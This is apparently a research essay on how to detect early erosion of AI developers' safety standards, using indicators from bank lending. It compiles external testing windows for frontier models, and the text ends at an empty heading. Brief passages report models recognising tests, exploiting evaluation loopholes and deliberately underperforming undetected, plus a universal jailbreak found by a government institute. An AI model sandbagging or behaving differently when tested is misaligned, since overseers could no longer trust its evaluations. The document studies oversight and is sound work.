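# Leading Indicators of Falling Safety Standards at Competing AI Developers

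## What counts as a falling safety standard, and how it could be measured early

A bank's lending standards are the conditions it sets for a loan, such as a minimum income, some collateral and a decent credit score. These standards tend to slip in a boom. A bank that refused a couple a mortgage last year because they earned too little may approve them this year on the same income because a competitor would. The couple pays for a while and any losses come later, but some of the loosening can show up in figures on new loans well before then.

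Similarly, if a rival is about to release a model, a company that builds the most capable AI models might release its own after checks that its staff would have called not thorough enough a year earlier. Outsiders would probably notice nothing on the day the company released it.

A safety standard here means whatever a developer requires itself to do or show before it trains, uses or releases a model. Erosion is a fall in the standard the developer applies in practice, relative to the model's risk, that is not explained by better methods or evidence. It is a separate question whether anyone could detect erosion early from numbers, and another whether competition causes it. Answering either requires knowing when in a model's life the checks take place.

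### How a model reaches release

A frontier model, one at or near the limit of what AI can currently do, begins with a long training run. This first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. In a second stage, developers adapt the model to particular uses, alternately adjusting and testing it until the results suit them. Testing therefore starts well before they announce a release.

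Developers usually use new AI models before the public does. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal use, starts from the expectation that the most advanced systems will first be used inside the companies that build them. METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, points out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that before any customer has access, thieves can steal a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), an employee can misuse it, and the model itself may pursue goals nobody intended. A test in the last week before release comes too late to prevent these harms.

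In dangerous-capability tests, a developer checks whether its model can help a novice make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computers, or do the work of AI researchers. The developer's safety framework is its published set of rules for running these tests and responding to the results. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises to strengthen safeguards or halt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found such thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks that companies had published by then, and conditions for stopping a release also in nine.

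External evaluators, either private bodies or government institutes, can sometimes test a near-final model for a limited time, called the testing window. For example, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that METR's test results were consistent with Anthropic's own judgement that the risk from automated AI research was low.

The developer then decides whether to release the model, delay it, cancel it or restrict who gets it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found that in most cases the chief executive keeps substantial discretion over this decision. A hold is a cancellation, delay or restriction made on safety grounds. Around the release, the developer publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

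GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, went through most of these steps. Before the release, OpenAI announced that only a group of testers would at first get the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation, which checks whether the model behaves as its makers intend and could block even internal use. It also reports that the model reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and lists the safeguards OpenAI strengthened in response. OpenAI (2026) published a system card at launch and was still amending it on September 22, after updating some evaluations.

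Much of this is voluntary, so a developer can often drop a check without breaking any law or telling anyone. Bengio and colleagues describe most risk management at AI companies as voluntary, although the EU and California have begun to write parts of it into law, including duties to publish. The rules are particularly loose for internal use. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), they blur the line between exempt research and regulated deployment, so a system used daily inside a company can escape them altogether. Outside testing is also mostly optional. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic and OpenAI highest on letting third parties repeat their tests, but both companies kept the right to decide whether to allow it. In early December 2026, six companies agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month, but Stan (2026) reports in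 *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

### The written standard and the applied one

AI developers have a written standard, which is mainly the safety framework, and an applied standard, which is what the company actually does before a release. Stelling and colleagues, who scored only the documents, warn that a company may do more in private than it promises in public, or may fail to do what it promised. Their example of such a failure is xAI, which released Grok 4 without a system card despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results.

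A safety standard erodes when the standard a developer applies in practice falls. The written standard is far easier to study because anyone can compare two versions, but a change in the text is only indirect evidence about practice. A company may tighten its testing while shortening the document, or rush its tests without changing the document.

A leading indicator changes before the harm, early enough for people to act. A coincident indicator changes at the same time as the harm, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. In mortgage lending, the terms on new loans are a leading indicator, missed payments are a roughly coincident one, and the bank's write-offs are a lagging one.

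Suppose an AI developer cuts its testing window from four weeks to two in March and releases the model in May. In August criminals use the model to break into hospital networks, and in December investigators publish their findings. The length of the testing window is a leading indicator, the number of break-ins is a coincident indicator, and the investigators' report is a lagging one. But the shorter window can serve as a warning in March only if somebody discloses it. If the figure first appears in the system card in May, the warning comes three months before the break-ins instead of five, and the model is already out. If the company then revises its framework in June to match what it has been doing since March, the revision comes three months after the standard fell but two months before the break-ins, so it can still be useful as a warning.

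### Erosion and three things that resemble it

A developer that drops a safety test may be cutting a corner, or it may have discovered that the test was useless. Safety frameworks are new, and all twelve that METR examined provide for their own revision. If a test for help with biological weapons turns out to reward textbook recall, so that models far too weak to help anyone pass it, dropping it doesn't lower the safety standard. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening. They add that this ambiguity may matter most when a change falls close to a high-stakes release.

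A published reason for changing a safety rule is some evidence that the company learned something, but it isn't conclusive, because a company under pressure will also offer reasons. Better signs of learning are that the evidence against the old rule existed before the change and that the new rule covers the same danger. Reviewers should also ask whether the company would have made the change if no model had been waiting for release.

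Testing can also take less time because the developer does the same tests faster. OpenAI used automated red-teaming on Astra, in which software searched for ways past the model's safeguards. Work that once took people three weeks might take software two days (both figures are invented). The standard stays the same if the fast test finds what the slow one would have found. A developer could check this by planting known flaws in a model and counting how many each method catches. If it reports only the number of days, outsiders can't tell whether the standard has fallen.

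Finally, a rule may disappear from one document because the developer has moved it to another. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of safety frameworks and coded each commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. A change counted as material if it altered at least one of six things:

- the scope of the commitment
- the threshold or trigger
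- who has to act
- how strongly the wording binds
- what the developer discloses
- what consequence a result has

Zhu also searched the companion documents that developers publish alongside their frameworks, to avoid counting a moved commitment as deleted. Anthropic's commitments on security audits, for instance, had moved to a separate compliance document. But Zhu's category of relocated commitments includes those that remain only in a section of non-binding recommendations, where they have no force even if their wording is unchanged. Someone therefore has to read each relocated commitment in its new place to check whether it is still binding.

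### Why an unchanged test can be a lower standard

A developer's safety standard can fall even if its tests stay the same, because a more capable model can do more damage if a test misses something. Similarly, a bank lowers its standard if it checks one payslip before lending 5,000 dollars and later checks only one before lending 500,000.

The test itself may also get weaker as models improve. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which could let dangerous abilities go undetected. In adversarial tests that pushed Astra to evade its monitors, OpenAI found that the model could deliberately underperform without being detected. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions.

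Suppose a test catches 90 of every 100 dangerous behaviours in an older model. If a newer model recognises the test half of the time and behaves well whenever it does, the same test, with the same hours and staff, would catch only 45. Every figure an outsider might track (days of testing, number of tests, pages in the system card) would stay the same.

A developer can also reasonably test a less risky model less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 assesses the model partly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, which is at least as capable overall and which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. This is sensible, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over to the new one. For the later Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, because recent incidents had made the company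 less certain.

An explicit risk tolerance would help most. It states the most harm a developer is prepared to accept, as a probability and a severity. Stelling and colleagues note that a stated tolerance gives a reference point that makes weakening visible. All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining one that outsiders could verify. Without one, anyone measuring erosion has to use proxies and compare each with the best available evidence of what the model can do.

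### Five questions for every indicator

Proxies can mislead, and the same five questions bring out most of the ways they do it. The testing window serves as the example.

1. What does it measure? The testing window counts days of access to a model. It does not reveal what the evaluators did with those days, or whether the developer acted on what they found.
2. How early does it move? A window closes before release, which is promising, but the figure may reach the public only with the system card or later.
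3. Who produces the number? A developer has an interest in making its own testing look thorough. An external evaluator has less of one, though it may depend on the developer for access to the next model.
4. What else could move it? Automation shortens testing, and so does a minor upgrade that needs less of it. Competition is one possible cause among several, and the length of the window cannot identify which.
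5. How could a developer game it? Gaming means improving the number without improving the thing it is meant to measure. A developer could hand over an early version, count the window from that day, and go on changing the model until a few days before release.

Four groups of indicators could be treated this way. The first is how long developers allow for safety testing and how promptly they report the results. The second is changes between versions of their written release rules. The third is the number of models they cancel, delay or restrict on safety grounds. The fourth is the staff and computing power they give to safety. Any of the four can indicate tighter or looser standards, so the record should include developers that lengthen their tests or cancel a release as well as those that hurry.

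## Which lending indicators gave warning before losses

Economists have decades of records on bad loans, so they can check which measures of lending standards changed before losses did. Several changed at least a year earlier. The records give less clear evidence on whether competition caused standards to loosen. The best-known survey of bank standards has mostly proved useful for predicting economic slowdowns rather than loan losses.

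### Why a sensible bank might stop checking

*Lending Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2006) offers an explanation of how rational banks can lower their standards in a boom. Each bank knows its own past customers but not those of its rivals. An applicant who is new to the bank may be borrowing for the first time, or may have been turned away by another bank as a bad risk. A bank that lends to every new applicant takes on its rivals' rejects, so it pays to screen. In a boom, many more people apply for a first loan, so the rejects become a smaller share of new applicants, and at some point screening everyone costs more than it saves.

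A simplified version with invented figures shows the switch. Suppose a good borrower earns the bank $1,000, a bad one costs it $2,000, and checking which kind an applicant is costs $400.

| | Quiet year | Boom |
|---|---|---|
| First-time borrowers | 40, of whom 36 are good | 400, of whom 360 are good |
| Other banks' rejects, all bad | 20 | 20 |
| Share of applicants who are bad | 40% | 14% |
| Profit if the bank checks everyone | $12,000 | $192,000 |
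| Profit if the bank lends to everyone | −$12,000 | $240,000 |
| Bad loans under the more profitable policy | 0 | 60 |

First-time borrowers are as reliable in the boom as they were before. The bank stops checking only because the mix of applicants has changed, and it goes from no bad loans to 60. The example leaves out competition over interest rates. In the model, this can be the efficient outcome, since many good borrowers get loans without the expense of screening. But the banks' loans are worse on average, which makes a crisis more likely.

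Here the boom triggers the loosening of lending standards. Theory alone doesn't settle whether having more rivals loosens or tightens them. In older models by Thorsten Broecker and Michael Riordan, each extra bank gives a bad borrower one more place to apply after a rejection, so every bank sees more applicants whom other banks have rejected and has reason to lend more cautiously.

Raghuram Rajan's *Why Bank Credit Policies Fluctuate* (1994) emphasizes reputation. Outsiders judge a bank's managers partly by comparing them with other managers. In good times few banks report losses, so a manager who admits to bad loans looks incompetent. Managers are therefore tempted to keep lending to shaky borrowers so that those borrowers can keep up their payments. When bad news hits the whole industry, every bank has losses to report and admitting them does little harm to a manager's reputation, so managers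 tighten standards at about the same time. If Rajan is right, standards should fall gradually and then tighten abruptly across many banks.

Allen Berger and Gregory Udell (2004) proposed a simpler cause, the institutional memory hypothesis. As time passes after a bust, fewer loan officers remember the early signs of a bad loan, which could happen even at a bank with no competitors. Fast growth makes the loss of experience worse because banks struggle to hire enough experienced officers, as Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven explain in their slides for *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*.

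These explanations only partly apply to AI developers. A developer that tests for an extra month may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, but it has no equivalent of the loan applicants that other banks have rejected. Its executives may well fear looking slower than their rivals, as the bank managers in Rajan's account feared looking incompetent. The fading-memory explanation fits least well, because the AI industry has not had a bust on the scale of a banking crisis.

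### Fifty million mortgage applications

US law requires most mortgage lenders in metropolitan areas to report the applications they receive, including those they reject. *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell’Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2009) uses more than 50 million of these records, from 387 metropolitan areas between 2000 and 2006. Over those years, subprime loans, which go to borrowers with weak or short credit histories, grew from 9% to 20% of all new mortgages. The records don't label subprime loans, so the paper relies on a government list of lenders that specialised in them.

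The researchers measured lending standards by the denial rate, which is the share of applications that lenders refuse, and the loan-to-income ratio, which is the size of the loan divided by the borrower's yearly income. A rising loan-to-income ratio suggests that lenders are accepting more risk. The researchers preferred the denial rate because measurement errors and fraud distort it less.

The main test was whether denial rates fell further in areas where applications rose faster. The economists controlled for local incomes, unemployment, self-employment, population and house prices, as well as permanent differences between areas and nationwide changes in each year. Among subprime lenders, a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of applications (on a log scale) went with a denial rate 4 percentage points lower. This is a noticeable but moderate change, since subprime lenders refused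 about half of all applications on average. Their loan-to-income ratios also rose. Lenders in the ordinary, or prime, market instead refused a slightly larger share as applications grew.

Refusal rates can fall without any change in lending standards if the applicants change, for example because a boom attracts safer borrowers. To account for this, the economists used about 5 million applications from 2000 to estimate how lenders' decisions depended on the applicant's income, the loan-to-income ratio, and several other characteristics. They then used these estimates to predict what share of each later year's applicants the lenders of 2000 would have refused, and subtracted that from the share actually refused.

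Suppose, using invented numbers, that lenders applying their 2000 standards would have refused 48% of an area's applicants in 2005, but they actually refused 43%. The applicants' recorded characteristics can't explain the 5-point difference, so it counts as a loosening of standards. After this correction, the subprime result was nearly as strong as before, but the prime result disappeared. The main weakness is that the records contain no credit scores, so applicants could have become more creditworthy in ways the economists couldn't see.

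The same method would suit AI developers, but each makes only a handful of release decisions a year, too few to estimate how it makes them. With more data, one could estimate how a developer decided on releases in 2024, given each model's test results, and then work out what it would have decided about its 2026 models by the same rules.

### What the entry of new lenders did

In the mortgage data, a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of lenders in an area was associated with a subprime denial rate 3 percentage points lower. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues also compared the decisions of incumbents, the lenders already active in an area, with the market share of new entrants. When entrants' share of subprime applications rose by 10 percentage points, incumbents' denial rate fell by about 1.5 points. The effect was about 0.2 points and barely significant in the prime market, and indistinguishable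 from zero for all lenders together.

The economists think newcomers with cheaper funding forced local incumbents to cut their standards. Newcomers paid an average of 2.7% interest on what they owed, compared with 2.9% for incumbents. It is unlikely that newcomers instead chose places where incumbents were already refusing unusually many people, because incumbents' earlier denial rates had almost no correlation with later entry.

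This evidence has limits. In one test, the economists used the number and income of people moving into each area to isolate changes in loan demand. The effect of the boom got stronger, but the effect of the number of lenders was no longer distinguishable from zero. Denial rates were also lower where lenders sold more of their loans to other institutions within a year. A lender that passes on the risk has less reason to screen borrowers, whether or not it has rivals.

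The abstract of the 2009 working paper lists the entry of new lenders among its main findings. The abstract of the journal version, *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell’Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2012), doesn't mention entry and attributes the loosening of standards to growing demand for loans. It also reports that lenders in fast-growing areas gave less weight to applicants' loan-to-income ratios. The effect of entry on incumbents is therefore best treated as a working-paper result, with weaker support than the link between booms and loosening.

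Areas where lending grew fastest between 2000 and 2004 had the sharpest rise in payments at least 60 days overdue between 2004 and 2006. The growth came before the late payments, as a warning sign should, but this comparison doesn't use denial rates, so it connects falling denial rates to later trouble only indirectly.

A single national figure might not have given warning either. Once the economists controlled for local conditions, including the boom itself, subprime denial rates varied little from year to year between 2002 and 2006. The evidence of loosening comes from comparing hundreds of places.

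### Bad loans that looked fine for years

Spanish data connect lending in booms to later defaults more directly. In *Credit Cycles, Credit Risk, and Prudential Regulation*, Gabriel Jiménez and Jesús Saurina (2006) used the Bank of Spain's register of individual loans to show that loans made while credit was growing quickly were more likely to default than loans made in slower periods. Losses followed the growth in lending only after a long lag. A separate study with Vicente Salas, which Dell'Ariccia and colleagues cite, found that banks asked for less collateral in booms and lent to riskier borrowers.

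The lag between looser lending and losses makes an early indicator valuable, but it also makes the loosening easy to deny while it is happening. Yuliya Demyanyk and Otto Van Hemert (2011), in *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, compared US subprime loans by the year lenders made them, adjusting for differences in borrowers, loan terms and the economy. The quality of new loans got worse for six years in a row before the crisis, but rising house prices hid much of the decline.

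Suppose a family borrows $190,000 to buy a $200,000 house and loses an income a year later. If the house is now worth $220,000, the family can sell it and repay the bank. If it is worth $180,000, selling it won't cover the debt and the family may default. The bank made the same poor loan in both cases, but in the first case its records show a loan repaid early.

AI developers could benefit from the same sort of luck. A model released after hurried tests may do no harm for a year because hospitals happened to patch their computers in time, or because nobody skilled tried to misuse it. The absence of incidents would then be weak evidence of the developer's standards. Demyanyk and Van Hemert in effect estimated how the loans would have performed without the help of rising house prices. Nobody has a comparable adjustment for AI incidents.

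Fast growth can make a default rate look low even without rising prices. *Issuer Quality and Corporate Bond Returns* (Greenwood and Hanson, 2013) recounts the investor Seth Klarman's argument about junk bonds, which are bonds from companies with poor credit ratings. In the 1980s, sellers promoted new junk bonds by pointing to the low default rate on recent ones. But companies were issuing so many bonds that the total used to calculate the rate was growing quickly. If 100 out of 2,000 bonds default, the rate is 5%. Adding 2,000 new bonds, too recent to have run into trouble, lowers it to 2.5% without making any bond safer. Incidents per AI user would fall in the same way during a rapid launch, so anyone using that measure should compare models at the same age.

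### Who borrows tells more than how much

Greenwood and Hanson's own indicator can be calculated before borrowers default. For each year from 1962 to 2008, they sorted US companies into ten groups by estimated risk of default, then compared the companies that had borrowed most with those that had borrowed little or repaid debt. The indicator equalled 1 if the heavy borrowers were on average one group riskier. A high value means that weak companies can borrow easily.

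High values of the indicator preceded poor returns on corporate bonds. For junk bonds, it explained 12% of the variation in returns relative to safe government bonds over the following year and 29% over the following three years. Most of its forecasting power was in the first two years. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with returns about 4.5% lower over the next year. High values also preceded higher default rates, so the indicator predicted actual losses as well as falling prices.

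Total credit growth was a weaker signal. It predicted poor returns by itself but added little once Greenwood and Hanson accounted for the quality of the borrowers. Their explanation is that total borrowing can rise for harmless reasons, such as good investment opportunities that affect every company. Weak companies respond more strongly to cheap credit, so comparing their borrowing with that of strong companies removes much of the effect of these shared causes. When total corporate debt grew by 1%, the debt of the safest fifth of companies grew by about 0.7% and that of the riskiest fifth by 1.3%. Extra borrowing by the riskiest fifth also predicted about twice as large a drop in returns as extra borrowing by the safest fifth.

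This suggests that the number of releases is a poor indicator of falling safety standards at AI developers, because companies may release more models when research is going well. A better indicator would be whether the additional releases are risky, for example models close to a capability threshold whose safeguards have had little testing.

The indicator's record is good but overstates its accuracy. In 14 of the years since 1962, it forecast significantly negative returns over the next three years, and returns were negative after 13 of them. But Greenwood and Hanson fitted the relationship to the same history they were forecasting, including later data that an investor in 1968 would not have had. Three-year periods that start in neighbouring years also overlap, so the 14 forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests.

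However, the indicator caught only part of the boom of 2004 to 2007, because it covers companies and much of the bad lending was in mortgages. Greenwood and Hanson also used a simpler measure that goes back to 1926, the share of new corporate bonds with a junk rating. It peaked in 1933, at the bottom of the Great Depression, even though weak companies were struggling to borrow. Safe companies had almost stopped issuing bonds, so the few risky ones made up a large share of a tiny total. Any indicator measured as a share of AI releases would have the same problem in a year with few releases.

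Greenwood and Hanson found negative expected returns hard to explain if investors were simply being paid for risk. They thought over-optimism after years of few defaults might be part of the reason, but they did not set out to test whether competition between lenders was responsible. An indicator can evidently give a useful warning while its users still disagree about the cause.

### Asking the loan officers

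The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, measures lending standards more directly, by asking banks whether they have changed them. Its Senior Loan Officer Opinion Survey began in 1967 and usually runs every quarter. The panel has 80 large domestic banks and 24 US branches and agencies of foreign banks, according to RegReport's *Despite tighter standards, lending for C&I picked up for larger firms* (2026). For each type of loan, banks report whether their standards over the past three months have tightened considerably, tightened somewhat, stayed basically unchanged, eased somewhat or eased considerably.

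Economists usually condense the answers into the net percentage, which is the share of banks that tightened minus the share that eased. In the July 2026 survey, 50 of the 55 banks that answered the question about loans to small firms (90.9%) reported no real change, according to Coleman (2026), in *Main Street Lending*. Suppose that four of the other five tightened and one eased (this split is invented). The net percentage would then be (4 − 1) ÷ 55, or about 5.5%. It would also be 5.5% if 27 banks had tightened, 24 had eased and four had stayed put, although nearly every bank would have changed its standards. The separate shares are therefore worth publishing alongside the net figure.

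The survey mostly records changes in lending standards rather than their level. In its *Senior Loan Officer Opinion Survey on Bank Lending Practices* (2026), the Federal Reserve instructs banks to answer "unchanged" if their policies stayed the same, even if those policies are strict or loose by longer-term norms. According to figures in the Federal Reserve's *Measuring Shocks to Banks’ Expectations for Lending Standards*, a net 68% of banks tightened standards for business loans in the second quarter of 2020, early in the pandemic, and a net 50% eased them a year later. Much of that easing presumably undid the emergency tightening, but the net percentage doesn't show whether banks returned to their old standards or loosened beyond them.

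Loan officers may also slant their answers because the Federal Reserve supervises many of their banks. *Listening to Loan Officers* (Lown, Morgan and Rohatgi, 2000) notes that they almost never reported a net easing between 1967 and 1977. Added together, their reported changes imply that credit should have been extremely tight by 1977. A survey of AI developers' safety staff would have the same problem if the employer or a regulator could identify the respondents.

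### Tightening before slowdowns is not easing before losses

Despite these flaws, the survey's answers helped to predict lending and output. Lown and colleagues found that business lending slowed after banks reported tighter standards, even after controlling for loan rates and economic growth. In the 1990s, the correlation was strongest about a year after the report. Between 1990 and 1998, the previous quarter's growth explained about 19% of the variation in US economic growth, and adding the loan officers' answers raised that to about 43%. Four of the five recessions before 2000 followed a sharp tightening. Cara Lown and Donald Morgan developed this work in *The Credit Cycle and the Business Cycle* (2006), which is now the standard reference.

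This evidence shows that when banks become more cautious, companies borrow less and the economy slows, although it is difficult to separate the banks' caution from weaker demand for loans. A warning of falling standards would instead depend on loans going bad some years after banks ease, which Lown and colleagues did not test. The nearest support comes from Greenwood and Hanson, whose indicator of risky borrowing tended to rise when loan officers reported easing, with a correlation of −0.51 between changes in the indicator and reported tightening. Because the indicator forecasts defaults, easing may forecast them too, but this is an inference from two separate relationships.

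The survey has also given wrong signals about recessions, which it is known for predicting. Loan officers were easing standards when the 1981–82 recession began, and tightened them only as the economy shrank. In 1998 they tightened after Russia defaulted on its debts, and lending slowed, but the next US recession did not start until 2001. The most striking false alarm came in 2022 and 2023, when banks tightened but no recession followed. According to the Federal Reserve economists' figures, the net share of banks tightening standards for business loans rose from 15% in the second quarter of 2022 to 39% in the first quarter of 2023. For commercial property loans, it reached 61%.

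The Federal Reserve dropped its questions about business lending standards from 1984 to 1990, perhaps because newly deregulated interest rates seemed a better guide. As a result, it has no readings for most of the junk-bond boom. It brought the questions back when people feared a shortage of credit. An indicator of AI safety standards would also be most at risk of being dropped when all seems well and the questions look like a nuisance.

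Recent Federal Reserve surveys show why levels and changes both matter. Banks reported tightening their standards for business loans in October 2025, January 2026 and April 2026, and leaving them basically unchanged in July 2026. But in July they also described those standards as generally easier than the midpoint of their range since 2005, as Derby (2026) reports in *Fed lending officer survey finds stable standard for many types of commercial*. Standards for every other type of loan were at the tighter end of their range. Someone who saw only the three quarters of tightening might have concluded that business credit was strict.

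In the Federal Reserve credit survey released on November 2, 2026, lending standards for large and medium-sized firms were again basically unchanged, while demand for business loans weakened for the first time in over a year (Xinhua Finance (新华财经), *美联储信贷调查*, 2026). In the euro area, a net 9% of banks tightened business lending standards in the third quarter, though only a net 5% had expected to (EconoTimes, *Euro area banks tighten business lending standards beyond expectations*, 2026).

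### What AI researchers could borrow

The largest obstacle to copying these indicators is the small number of AI developers. The mortgage study had about 2,650 combinations of area and year to compare, while METR found only twelve companies with published safety frameworks. In a survey of twelve developers, the net percentage would move by 8 points if one changed its answer from "unchanged" to "eased".

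The disasters that AI safety frameworks are meant to prevent are also far too rare to test indicators against. Economists can test lending indicators because thousands of borrowers default even in a good year. AI researchers could use lesser events, such as safeguards that fail after release, but these may have different causes from disasters.

Finally, loans are easier to compare than AI models because they are measured in dollars. A $200,000 mortgage in Ohio is roughly comparable to one in Texas, and the borrower's income gives some idea of whether it is too large. A new AI model might be a small upgrade or the most capable system yet built, and there is no agreed way to measure its dangers against its safeguards.

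| Lending indicator | Lead time | What it foretold | Failures | Closest AI counterpart | Where the comparison breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial rate | Roughly two years or more | Late payments, but only through its link to fast growth in lending | Little movement nationally after controls | Share of models that a developer holds back | Few decisions, and outsiders may never hear of a cancelled model |
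| Loan-to-income ratio | Similar to the denial rate | The same, with the same indirect link | False incomes on applications distort it | A model's dangerous abilities relative to its safeguards | No common scale for either |
| Growth in lending | Several years in Spain | More defaults on loans made in booms | Also rises for harmless reasons | Number of releases per year | Releases differ enormously in size and risk |
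| Quality of loans by year made | Up to six years | The subprime crisis | Rising house prices hid the decline | Serious flaws found in each model at the same age | Few models, and no way to adjust for luck |
| Riskiness of corporate borrowers | One to three years | Poor bond returns and more defaults | Caught only part of the 2004–2007 boom; the junk-rated share peaked falsely in 1933 | Share of releases near or above a capability threshold | A handful of models can swing the share |
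| Loan officer survey | One quarter to about a year | Slower lending and growth after tightening | Missed 1981–82; false alarms in 1998 and 2022–2023 | Anonymous survey of safety staff and external evaluators | About a dozen developers, and no record linking easing to harm |

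## Measuring the time allowed for safety testing and reporting

Information on how long evaluators get with a new AI model is scattered across system cards and evaluators' reports, and for many models none is published. Economists who studied mortgage lending, by contrast, had millions of records in one format. The reported testing periods since September 2024 range from three working days to a little over three weeks. They haven't shrunk steadily, but nearly all fall well short of the 20 business days listed as appropriate in the EU's code of practice for AI developers.

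### One row for each model and evaluator

A developer may give one evaluator a week with a model and another only three days, so each combination of model and evaluator needs its own row. The row should hold four dates: when the evaluator first got access, when it got the version that the developer later released, when it stopped testing, and when the developer released the model.

People use "testing time" to mean several things. Days of access run from when the evaluator can first use the model until the developer withdraws access or releases the model. Days of work are those on which the evaluator's staff run tests or study the results. Days with the released version start when the developer stops changing the model.

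OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, on November 19, 2025. According to METR's log of its work on the model, it received an early version on November 4 and another on November 7. On November 11 it learned that the second version was the final one, and on November 12 that a bug might have distorted its results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on November 14, ten days after it first got access but only three days after it learned which version was final.

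| What one counts | Dates in November 2025 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First access to release | 4th to 19th | 15 days |
| First access to draft report | 4th to 14th | 10 days |
| Access to the final version before the draft | 7th to 14th | 7 days |
| Bug warning to draft report | 12th to 14th | 2 days |

METR describes the evaluation as taking two weeks. The two-day figure is the harshest reading, because METR could continue testing after it sent the draft. But everything it published dates from after the bug warning, except for some results labeled as coming from the early version.

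OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. This single technique got past the safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem in the version it provided kept the institute from checking whether the final ones worked. OpenAI reports that they blocked all the serious jailbreaks that its other outside testers had found and verified. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public had only OpenAI's own statement as evidence for this. A table of testing windows should list the institute as having zero days with the released safeguards, however long it had the model.

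The number of people testing matters as much as the number of days. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, assume constant staffing, so that more days always mean more hours of expert work. In practice staffing can vary, so records of testing time should include the headcount. They should also include the depth of access. Charnock and colleagues distinguish evaluators who can only send a model questions and read its answers from those who can also see some of its internal calculations, or retrain it. A week of deep access may well reveal more than two weeks of questions and answers.

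If a document gives no date, the cell should stay blank. Counting back from the release could overstate the testing time, because an evaluator that got a model seven days before launch may not have tested it for all seven days. If two sources disagree, the table should show both figures.

### The windows on record

miclchen's list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* is a useful starting point. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so each entry is worth checking against the original document before relying on it. The entries for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.5 match METR's log and OpenAI's system card. For GPT-4.5, METR confirms that it received an earlier version of the model a week before release.

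The table below uses these sources and counts weekdays, including the first and last, but ignores public holidays. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body. Apollo Research tests models for deception, and SecureBio is a nonprofit that works on biological risks.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Window on record | Weekdays | Share of 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
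| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment began about seven months before release | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside experts | About ten weeks before release, for the group as a whole | Unknown | Unknown |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | September 3 to 9 | 5 | 25% |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | 25% |
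| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | About 5 | 25% |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 10 to 15 | 50–75% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | July 10 to August 1 | 17 | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK institute | From September 22, a week before release | At most 5 | 25% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | November 4 to 14 | 9 | 45% |
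| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days from November 13 | 6 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | 5 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | 3 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Less than the 12 days between first access and release | Unknown | Unknown |
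| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | April 2 to 9 | 6 | 30% |

These rows cover only tests with published durations, so they aren't a random sample. Other evaluators may have had much more or less time.

There is less information about testing time for the newest models. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI previewed in June 2026, with access to the final version and the model's raw reasoning. METR's summary doesn't give the dates of access, although METR gave dates or an approximate duration for o1-preview, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses and hardening its safeguards, but that describes OpenAI's own work, not the time outside testers had. The list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, 2026,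 but doesn't give a testing period. It has no entry for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

Models without a published testing window may have had long tests, short tests or no tests by outsiders, so the table should list them as unknown rather than zero. The share of major releases with a published window is also worth tracking. If that share falls, the average published window could look healthy only because it no longer includes the hurried tests.

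### Did testing fall from months to days?

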